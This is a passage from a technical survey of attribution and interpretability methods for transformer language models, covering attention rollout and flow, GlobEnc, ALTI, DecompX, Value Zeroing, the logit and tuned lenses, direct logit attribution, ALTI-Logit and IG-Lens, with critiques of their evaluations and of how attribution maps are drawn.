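| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
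| Layer 1, position 3 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.025, 0.45, 0.525 |
| Layer 2, position 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.4 |

The rollout for position 1 after layer 2 is a weighted sum of the three layer-1 rows:

0.55 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.05 × (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) + 0.4 × (0.025, 0.45, 0.525) = (0.3425, 0.39, 0.2675)

Token 2 contributes the most to position 1's hidden state, even though position 1 put 0.8 of its layer-2 attention on position 3. This is because position 3's hidden state already contained much of token 2's contribution by then.

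Attention flow uses the same averaged weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen hidden state. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. In the example, the flow from token 2 is 0.3 through position 1, 0.05 through position 2 and 0.4 through position 3, for a total of 0.75. Tokens 1 and 3 get 0.625 and 0.55. The scores don't add up to 1 because each token's flow is calculated separately. They are also more even than in rollout.

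Flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give d × n² steps for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, that is about 3 million steps for rollout and 10 trillion for flow.

The table shows how well the scores for [CLS] in the verb-number model matched two other measures, blank-out and the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

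| Compared with | Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
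| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow clearly improve on raw attention in the upper layers. But raw attention from layer 1 alone matches blank-out almost as well as the full rollout. The methods also did much worse on a larger model with a less clear-cut task. In a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify movie reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

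One reason may be that rollout fixes the residual connection's share at one half, a value Abnar and Zuidema assumed rather than measured. The ranking of tokens depends on this share. If attention contributes only a tenth of each new hidden state in the three-token example, the rollout for position 1 becomes about (0.84, 0.07, 0.09). Token 1 now dominates, and token 3 ranks above token 2.

In decoders, rollout is biased towards the start of the text, because the first position can attend only to itself. Whatever rollout assigns to that position stays there, while later positions pass part of their share to earlier ones at each layer. If every position in a 12-layer decoder spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to, rollout attributes 94% of the final hidden state at position 3 to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only encoders, warn about this bias and recommend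 correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

### Vector lengths and the residual connection

An attention weight is only a multiplier. If the vector it multiplies is short, even a large weight adds little. In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of the vector that actually arrives. With f_h(x_j) as the vector that head h computes from position j, the score is:

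‖z(i←j)‖, where z(i←j) = Σ_h a_h(i, j) f_h(x_j)

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) added the residual connection and the first normalisation to the analysis. The residual connection adds x_i to the term that position i receives from itself. Normalisation divides every term by the same number, computed from the whole vector, so the terms still sum to the normalised vector.

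This allowed them to measure the residual share, which rollout fixes at one half. Their mixing ratio is the length of the combined vector arriving from other positions, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the vector a position keeps from itself. The ratio was low in BERT, so each layer mostly preserved the vectors it received.

However, small amounts of mixing can add up. A position that kept 83% of its own token's share at each of 12 layers would end with about 11%, close to Brunner and colleagues' final median of 10.7%. But the two measures don't fully agree, because Brunner and colleagues' share falls to 30.6% in the first layer. Above layer 1, the vector that the residual connection preserves is already a mixture, so a low ratio doesn't mean that a position still holds mostly its own word.

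### Including both normalisations: GlobEnc

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the score to the second normalisation and the residual connection around the feed-forward network. It leaves out the feed-forward network's output because the network's activation function is nonlinear. Rollout then multiplies the resulting matrices. It omits the fixed identity term because the scores already include the residual connection.

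To test each addition, they trained BERT-base on three classification tasks: SST-2, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and HateXplain (hate speech). They compared each token's final score for [CLS] with the length of its gradient-times-input vector. The table gives the average rank correlations, with rollout used throughout.

| What the single-layer score includes | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
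|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

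The second row is rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it, which was useless on these tasks. Measuring the residual share helped, and using vector lengths helped more. Including only the first normalisation made the scores much worse. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have extreme weights in a few dimensions, and that these weights tend to be opposites. They suspect that the two partly cancel, so a score that includes only one is distorted.

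Multiplying across layers was also necessary. On SST-2, single-layer scores had an average correlation of at most 0.41, whereas the combined scores reached 0.78. At layer 1, the correlation was −0.47, because [CLS] initially draws mainly on itself. The first columns of a GlobEnc map are therefore a poor guide to which words matter for the label, although they may correctly describe what [CLS] contains at that depth.

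The reference in this test is weak because gradient times input has the problems described in the previous section. Modarressi and colleagues also adapted Hidden Token Attribution as a second reference for single layers, but it was so slow that they could use only 256 sentences. It took about two hours, while all the other maps together took five seconds.

### Including direction: ALTI

Measuring each position's contribution by the length of its vector ignores the vector's direction. Suppose a hidden state (2, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) from one position and (−1, 1) from another. Their lengths give them shares of about 0.69 and 0.31. But the second vector is perpendicular to the sum, so it adds nothing in the sum's direction.

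For this reason, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, measure how close each contribution comes to the attention block's output. Their method is called ALTI. With y_i as that output and T_i(x_j) as the part from position j, the score before scaling is:

max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖)

Length here is the sum of the absolute values, which gives extreme dimensions less influence than the usual length does. The scores in each row are scaled to add up to 1, and rollout combines the layers. In the example, the first vector gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gets 4 − 4 = 0, so the first gets all the credit.

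Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting tokens and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. Comprehensiveness is the average drop after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. The results below are for BERT on SST-2, on longer movie reviews from IMDB and on verb agreement.

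| Method | SST-2: comp. / suff. | IMDB: comp. / suff. | Agreement: comp. / suff. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI also gave more consistent rankings than the gradient methods across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points. Most of its advantage comes from the distance score. When Ferrando and colleagues replaced it with vector lengths but kept rollout, comprehensiveness on SST-2 fell to 0.134. Adding the second normalisation made almost no difference, although it was essential to GlobEnc.

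Because ALTI cuts scores off at zero, it can't show when a token works against the rest of a hidden state. It also omits the feed-forward network and the classifier, so it gives the same scores for every possible label. ALTI-Logit, a later extension, adds the output step.

### Carrying vectors instead of shares: DecompX

Rollout, attention flow, GlobEnc and ALTI all lose information by reducing each transfer to a single number before combining the layers. Suppose token 2 reaches [CLS] along two routes, and one route adds a vector v while the other adds −v. The two contributions cancel, but rollout still adds up two positive shares for token 2.

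Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by splitting every hidden state into one vector per input token and carrying these parts through the model:

1. At layer 0, each position has one part, its own embedding.
2. Attention multiplies the parts by the same weights and matrices as the full vectors. Parts from the same token are added together, while different tokens stay separate.
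3. The residual connection adds each token's old part to its new one.
4. Normalisation divides every part by the divisor computed from the full vector.
5. For the activation function, each number in a part is multiplied by the ratio of the function's output to its input, computed from the full vector.
6. Each bias is divided among the parts, with more going to long parts that point along the same line as the bias.
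7. After the last layer, the parts at [CLS] go through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative contribution to each label's logit.

Step 5 keeps the sum of the parts exactly equal to the output. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and −2 to the input of an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. The input and output are both 1, so the ratio of output to input is 1 and both parts stay the same. If the parts are 2 and −3 instead, the output is zero and both parts become zero. The 2 is then attributed nothing, although it would have passed through without the −3.

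Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently did better than both gradient methods and earlier vector methods in standard faithfulness tests. But it takes the attention weights as given, so, like the version of LRP that freezes them, it leaves out how the input tokens affect those weights.

The signed scores exist only after the classifier. To make a map for an earlier layer, you still have to reduce each part to a number, usually its length, which loses the sign. The parts also take more storage, since a text of 100 tokens has 10,000 of them per layer, compared with 100 hidden states.

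### What the feed-forward network changes

The feed-forward network can't move information between positions, but each vector it receives already mixes contributions from different tokens, and the network can amplify one token's contribution and shrink another's. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this changes single-layer maps based on vector lengths.

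To divide up the activation function's output, they used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For a function g applied to a sum S, the share of one term x_j is:

x_j ∫₀¹ g′(αS) dα = x_j g(S) / S

This holds because g(0) = 0. DecompX uses the same ratio, so the two methods treat the activation function identically and differ mainly in how they handle biases and combine layers.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed maps before and after each component on 992 Wikipedia excerpts. They scored the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network scored 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, a small decoder. Normalisation changed the maps more, scoring 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feed-forward network had its largest effect in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

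The residual connection and normalisation that follow the feed-forward network undo much of this change. In most layers, the vector carried by the residual connection was more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. Normalisation then shrank the few dimensions in which that output was largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalisation shrinks most, the feed-forward network's score fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

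Leaving out the feed-forward network may therefore harm GlobEnc and ALTI less than the network's size suggests, except in layers such as BERT's tenth and eleventh, where the cancellation was weaker. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared maps with each other rather than with the model's output and did not combine the layers.

### Removing one value at a time: Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023), intervenes in a layer instead of decomposing it. It replaces the value vector at position j with zeros in every head, reruns the layer and compares the new output at position i with the original. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs, which measures the change in direction. Queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do not change. Because the comparison uses the layer's final output,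 it accounts for the feed-forward network, both residual connections and both normalisations.

Each test sentence contains a masked word whose form depends on a cue word elsewhere in the sentence. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do". BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases before further training and 99% after it, so it must have used the cues. Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight than the other mixing scores did. Raw attention was worse than random scores at picking out the cue words.

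Mohebbi and colleagues then measured how easily a separate classifier could tell singular from plural using the hidden state at [MASK]. Across the layers, the classifier's performance had a rank correlation with the cue words' Value Zeroing score of 0.65 in the original model and 0.64 in the further-trained one. For gradient times input, the correlations were −0.96 and −0.99. They conclude that gradient methods are unreliable for layer-wise analysis.

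That conclusion doesn't follow, because correct gradient scores could produce a strong negative correlation. The scores measure how much the output depends on the hidden state at the cue's position, which is question (a). As information about number moves from "pictures" to [MASK], the output should depend less on the position the information leaves, as it did in the "not good" model, while number should become easier to decode at [MASK].

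To test the whole model, Mohebbi and colleagues used rollout to combine scores across layers and compared the results with blank-out. Value Zeroing did best, but its correlations were only 0.26 and 0.31. The DecompX paper criticises this test for relying on rollout and calls the metric naive. Removing one value at a time can also miss redundancy. If two positions carry the same information, removing either one may change little, so both can get low scores.

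### Conflicting results and larger decoders

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing each came first in the paper that introduced them. Their tests differ, and so do the results for the same method:

| Method, combined with rollout | Match with gradient times input, SST-2 | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Match with blank-out, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.24 | 0.074 | −0.07 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.174 | −0.09 |
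| ALTI | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | Not tested | Not tested | 0.31 |

The figures in the last column are for the further-trained BERT. GlobEnc closely matches gradient times input on SST-2 but is unrelated to blank-out on the agreement task. Part of the difference may come from the task, but a high score on one test is still weak evidence that a mixing map will be right for another model or question. The most consistent finding is that attention weights with rollout do badly in all three columns.

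Most of this evidence comes from BERT and similar encoders. Suzuki and colleagues' 2026 comparison of baselines also used BERT-base. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger decoder, Llama 3.1-8B, on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. Its method, MACS, takes the strongest attention from the last position to each input position in every layer and multiplies these values across layers. A minimum value at each layer prevents a single low value from erasing a token's score.

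They measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also removed tokens from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and compared how much the generated text changed. A larger gap between the two orders means a more faithful ranking.

| Method | Ranking of answer tokens | Gap in the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
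| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan (changes attention and measures the effect) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was barely better than random at finding the answer. Lan and colleagues attribute this to rollout adding up many weak paths in a deep model, but the bias towards early tokens could also have contributed. The first column mainly measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model relied on the words a person would mark. It also uses the best step in each generated answer, which raises every method's score. The removal test is a better measure of faithfulness, and MACS and AttnLRP performed about equally well on it.

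The MACS result is surprising because the method ignores mixing. It treats attention to a position in an upper layer as attention to the word that entered there, the mistake rollout was meant to correct. It may work here because the answer is a stretch of the passage, and strong direct attention to those positions may be enough to find it. This shortcut would be riskier on a task where the model has to combine several words before using them, as in the "not good" example.

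## Dividing a prediction among the layers

Mixing maps show which tokens have reached a hidden state, but not the depth at which the model's prediction forms, which is question (d). Researchers have studied this question mostly in decoders, where each layer adds its output to a running sum and the model computes the logits from the final sum. Some methods compute a prediction from the running sum after each layer, while others divide the final score among the layers.

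### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the last one. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix W:

lens_l(t) = W · norm(h_l(t))

A softmax then turns these logits into probabilities. The method comes from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The predictions from earlier layers were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and showed the correct "oregressive" only in later layers.

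In a normal forward pass, the layers after layer l add their own updates before the final normalisation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting all of these updates to zero.

Nothing guarantees that the result will make sense. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compensate in the next, and its output would stay the same while the lens produced nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, and the usual penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones.

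The values for different layers cannot be meaningfully added, because each one reflects the contributions of every layer up to that point. For example, if the lens gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 after layer 10, 0.7 after layer 11 and 0.9 after layer 12, the sum of 1.8 has no meaning.

### What a row of the grid means

Each row of a logit-lens grid tracks a different prediction, so comparing the rows doesn't show which input tokens had the most influence. In a grid for "the film was good", the row labeled "film" shows guesses about the word after "film". A bright cell in that row means that one guess has a high score, not that "film" affected the end of the sentence.

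One of the blog post's examples shows the difference. The prompt mentions that people sometimes use "plasma" for a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts a second "plasma", and this prediction appears in the lens only in the last few layers. The model presumably copied the word from its first occurrence, but the row for the first "plasma" shows predictions for the token after it, a comma. To see how a single prediction develops, you read only the row for the position that produces it.

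### The tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on some other decoders. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the predictions were not interpretable before layer 21.

They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap (a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match) was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

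The tuned lens corrects for the differences between layers by adjusting the hidden state before applying the logit lens:

tuned_l(t) = lens(A_l h_l(t) + b_l)

The matrix A_l can rotate and stretch the vector, and b_l shifts it. This shift can stand in for the average of the updates that the logit lens sets to zero. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate A_l and b_l for each layer to match the model's final output, leaving the model unchanged. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

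A trained lens could pick up information that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the model's hidden states that most affected the tuned lens, then removed them. Removing them tended to affect the model's output strongly too. Still, the tuned lens shows how well a simple trained map can predict the final output from a given depth. Part of that map can imitate what later layers do, so the model may not have finished the computation by that depth even when the prediction is good.

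The tuned lens values do not add up across layers either. The two lenses can also show the same prediction appearing at different layers, so a claim that a prediction is present by some layer depends on the lens.

More elaborate lenses are not always better. The J-Lens, proposed by the AI company Anthropic, is also meant to correct for the differences between early and final layers. In a 2026 forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But the logit lens already works well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about models like GPT-Neo.

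### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides the final logit instead of reading a new one at every layer. It uses the fact that the last hidden state at the readout position is the embedding plus everything the layers added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, build their analysis of small transformers on this sum. With Δ_l as the vector that layer l added:

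h_L = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L

Multiplying by w, the readout vector for the chosen token, splits the logit in the same way:

logit = (w · h_0 + w · Δ_1 + … + w · Δ_L) / s

Layer l's share is w · Δ_l / s, where s is the divisor in the final normalisation. The method computes s once from the complete vector h_L and then treats it as a constant. The shares add up to the logit, apart from any bias. Researchers can split each share further, between attention and the feed-forward network or among individual heads.

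Dividing the difference between two logits among the layers is usually better than dividing a single logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a layer that raises every logit by 5 gets a large share of the chosen logit without changing any probability.

Treating s as a constant hides some effects. Suppose a vector has two entries and w is (1, 0). Layer 1 produces (2, 0) and layer 2 adds (0, 2). Under RMSNorm, the logit lens gives 1.41 after layer 1 and 1.00 after layer 2, because layer 2 made the vector longer and so increased the divisor. Direct logit attribution gives layer 1 a share of 1 and layer 2 a share of 0. These shares add up to the correct logit, but they don't show that layer 2 lowered it.

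The method also counts only a layer's direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates this from the indirect effect, which comes from what later layers compute after receiving the layer's output. In the "not good" model, layer 1 adds −3 to the number at "good" and nothing to the number at [CLS], so its share of the output is zero. But without layer 1, the output would be 1 instead of −2.

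Large shares can also cancel each other out. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons remove information that earlier layers added. If layer 3 adds 5 to a logit and layer 8 subtracts 5, the map shows two strong cells of opposite sign, although their net effect on the logit is zero.

### Additive across layers, or complete at each layer

Direct logit attribution is additive across layers, so the shares of all the layers sum to the output. Conductance is complete at each layer, which means that each layer's column alone sums to the whole change in the output. The totals for the "not good" model, with a baseline of zero, show the difference.

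| Method | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, column totals | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The conductance row sums to −6 because it counts the output of −2 three times. Equal column totals therefore do not mean the layers contributed equally.

Direct logit attribution shows how the final score at one position builds up from layer to layer, but on its own it does not show which input tokens the score came from.

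### Splitting each layer's share by token: ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit adds the missing input tokens. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combine direct logit attribution with ALTI, the mixing measure based on distances between vectors:

1. Take the vector that attention adds at the readout position in layer l.
2. Split it into the parts that came from each position, and multiply each part by the readout vector w. This shows how much each position's hidden state added to the logit.
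3. Use ALTI to estimate what share of each input token is in those hidden states.
4. Divide each position's contribution among the input tokens according to these shares.
5. Repeat for every layer, and add up the results if you want one score per token.

In the paper's example, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". At one layer, the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

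The result is a map of input tokens by layers, and its scores can be negative. The rows stand for input tokens at every layer, as in a type (b) map, and each column shows what that layer's attention added to the prediction. For "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. ALTI-Logit attributed this preference mainly to the subject, "report", rather than to "Impressionists", the plural noun closer to the verb.

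The token scores do not add up to the whole logit, because ALTI-Logit does not divide the feed-forward networks' shares among the tokens, and these shares can matter. Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward neuron in an upper layer that consistently favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that". Its output depends on those words, but a token map made only from attention doesn't show that dependence.

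The researchers tested the method on sentences in which a grammatical rule or the story identifies the word that determines the answer. They ranked the tokens by score and divided 1 by that word's rank, so a perfect method scores 1. The table gives the averages for GPT-2 small. "Logit" is the same method without step 3, so it treats each hidden state as if it still belonged entirely to its original token.

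| Task | Random | Gradient times input | Gradient length | Erasing tokens | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "himself" or "herself" | 0.699 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.959 | 0.827 | 0.964 |
| Noun number after "this" or "these" | 0.459 | 0.387 | 0.363 | 0.350 | 0.737 | 0.646 |
| Verb number, with a distracting noun | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.617 | 0.557 | 0.802 | 0.949 |
| Verb number, subject about 16 tokens away | 0.249 | 0.222 | 0.433 | 0.371 | 0.454 | 0.566 |
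| Which of two people receives an object | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "also" or "ever" after "even" | 0.599 | 0.495 | 0.785 | 0.663 | 0.445 | 0.417 |

Tracing the mixing helped most with verb agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. It made the scores worse when the deciding word came just before the noun. In the last task, ALTI-Logit did worse than random, so the paper's claim that it consistently beats the gradient and erasure methods is too strong.

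The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes that the model used the word a grammarian would point to. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences in which more than one word shows the verb's number. In "Many people have", for example, both "many" and "people" are plural, so the model could have used either. Their comparison of correct and incorrect predictions in GPT-2 XL is more closely tied to the model's behaviour. The deciding words tended to contribute less when the model was wrong.

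They also tested the layer-by-layer split on a German–English translation model, using the logit updates to match source words to their translations. Measured against human annotations, this method's error rate was 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights and 36.4% for a gradient method. These results are from the best layer, and the test used the hidden states' contributions without tracing them back through ALTI.

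### Dividing a probability: IG-Lens

Layers that contribute equally to a logit difference can change the probability by different amounts. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and two layers in turn each add 2 to the logit difference, starting from zero. The first layer raises the probability of the favored option by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it by 0.10, to 0.98.

IG-Lens, which Nguyen released as a preprint in June 2026, divides the probability itself. It follows a path from a baseline vector through the hidden states of some chosen layers to the last one, integrating gradients along each segment. At every point on the path, the output function f applies only the final normalisation, the output matrix and the softmax. The integral over a segment is therefore the difference between the probabilities at its two ends. With l_1, l_2, … as the chosen layers:

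credit(l_j) = f(h at l_j) − f(h at l_(j−1))

These credits form a telescoping sum. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final probability minus the probability at the baseline.

Applying f to a hidden state gives the logit-lens probability, so each layer's credit after the first is the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities. The first credit is measured from the baseline. The integration adds nothing to the result, and the estimator Nguyen recommends uses no gradients.

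Nguyen criticises the logit lens as biased and notes that its probabilities can fall as well as rise with depth. IG-Lens has the same weaknesses, since it subtracts the same numbers. In a model like GPT-Neo, it would probably give the early layers almost no credit only because the lens can't decode them.

The table gives the credits for the "Hanoi" example, in which Nguyen chose layers 12 to 16 by hand.

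| Token | Layers 12 to 14 together | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.013 | 0.710 | 0.213 | 0.936 |
| "capital" | 0.911 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Last piece of "Hanoi" | 0.219 | 0.190 | 0.591 | 1.000 |

For the last piece of "Hanoi", the lens probability is almost exactly 1 at layer 16. Subtracting the credits gives about 0.41 at layer 15 and 0.22 at layer 14.

These credits depend on the choice of layers. If Nguyen had left out layer 15, its credit would have gone to layer 16, for a total of 0.78. The credit for layer 12 covers everything from the baseline up to that layer, including the effects of the first eleven layers. The choice of layers also affects what Nguyen calls the onset, the earliest chosen layer by which half of the credit has accumulated (ignoring signs). The onset for "capital" is layer 12, but no token could have an earlier onset here because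 layer 12 was the first chosen. Including every layer would avoid both problems.

Even then, the credits would leave out effects that pass through later layers. Nguyen recommends measuring a layer's total effect with a decomposition in the style of direct logit attribution, but that leaves out the same indirect effects. Measuring the total effect requires rerunning the later layers after changing the hidden state, as activation patching does.

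Nguyen proposes testing the onset by removing layers one at a time and checking whether it predicts which removal lowers the token's probability most. The preprint reports no results from this test, and its code page had none as of 7 August 2026. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because removing a layer also removes its indirect effects through later layers. In the "not good" model, for example, removing either layer changes the output, but only layer 2 gets any credit.

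## Drawing the map and putting layers on one scale

Most of the methods above return several scores for each cell, such as one for every number in a hidden state or one for every attention head. To draw a map, you have to reduce each cell's scores to a single number, choose which positions to show and turn the numbers into colours. Each step can mislead a reader even if the scores are correct.

### Reducing a vector to one number

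Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers, with scores of +3 and −3. Their sum is 0, so the cell is blank in a map of sums, but it is bright in a map of vector lengths because the length of the vector of scores is √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24.

Only the sum preserves completeness. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the length with the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of dimensions. The mean ranks positions in the same order, but in BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, every column total is 768 times smaller.

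*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) uses the length, as Ramnath and colleagues did. The length loses the sign and also adds up noise. If 768 scores alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, they sum to zero but have a length of 0.28. That cell looks brighter than one with a single nonzero score of 0.25, even though only the latter has a net effect.

In modern decoders, switching from the sum to the length would also fill in the nearly blank readout cell described earlier, but it would not fix the problem because the length has no fixed relation to the logit.

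### Signed and absolute scores

A signed map needs two colours that meet at a neutral shade for zero. Taking absolute values allows a simpler scale, but it gives opposing evidence the same colour. At layer 0 of the "not good" model, "not" scores −3 and "good" scores +1. A reader of the absolute map could mistake "not" for the strongest evidence that the sentence is positive.

The choice also matters when you average maps over many texts. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, calculates both the signed mean and the absolute mean of each token's scores. A token that scores +0.4 in half of its occurrences and −0.4 in the other half has a signed mean of 0 and an absolute mean of 0.4. The signed mean shows whether the token tends to support the label, and the absolute mean shows how strongly it counts in either direction.

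### Merging word pieces and averaging heads

Tokenisers split many words into pieces, whose scores can be summed or averaged to give one score per word. If "disastrous" has three pieces that score 0.2 each, its sum is 0.6 and its mean is 0.2. It therefore looks more important than an unsplit word that scores 0.4 in a map of sums, but less important in a map of means. Summing keeps the column total but favours words with many pieces.

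Above layer 0, merging the rows for a word's pieces combines positions rather than parts of the word. In a decoder, only the last of these positions can draw on the whole word, so a merged row doesn't show where the model put the word together.

Attention maps have a similar problem when the weights from several heads are combined. Suppose one of twelve heads gives "not" a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, while every head gives a comma 0.1. Averaging ranks the comma first, with 0.1 against 0.075 for "not". Taking the maximum ranks "not" first, but that one head may add very little to the hidden state.

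### Normalising each layer separately

Normalising a layer usually means dividing its scores by their total. Suppose a token scores 0.4 in both a lower and an upper layer. In the lower layer, the two other tokens score 0.8 each, so the first token's share is 0.4 / 2.0 = 20%. In the upper layer, the other two score 0.1 each, so the first token's share is 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%. The token seems to gain importance, although only the other tokens' scores changed.

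Ramnath and colleagues scaled each layer's scores to add up to 1 over the words of the passage, leaving out the question. Their maps would therefore not show importance moving from the question to the passage between two layers.

Normalisation makes more sense for comparing methods whose scores have different units. For this purpose, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores. Dividing by the ordinary sum can greatly inflate signed scores, because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, 3.0 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so they would become 30 and −29.

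Dividing each layer's scores by the highest score in that layer gives every column a cell in full colour, so one token seems to stand out clearly even in a layer whose scores are all noise.

Plots often combine several of these choices. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) plots absolute, normalised scores at five layers for the four frequent tokens with the highest scores. Such a plot cannot show the sign of a score, changes in a layer's total or the scores of other tokens.

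### One scale for all layers

A common scale keeps the differences between layers but can make layers with low scores look blank. If the highest score is 5 in layer 12 and 0.05 in layer 2, the brightest cell in layer 2 uses only 1% of the colour range. A logarithmic scale would make that cell visible, but it makes a tenfold difference look small and cannot show zero or negative scores without an adjustment.

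Clipping gives every score above a limit the same colour, so with a limit of 1, scores of 1 and 50 look identical. Without clipping, the score of 50 could make the rest of the map look empty.

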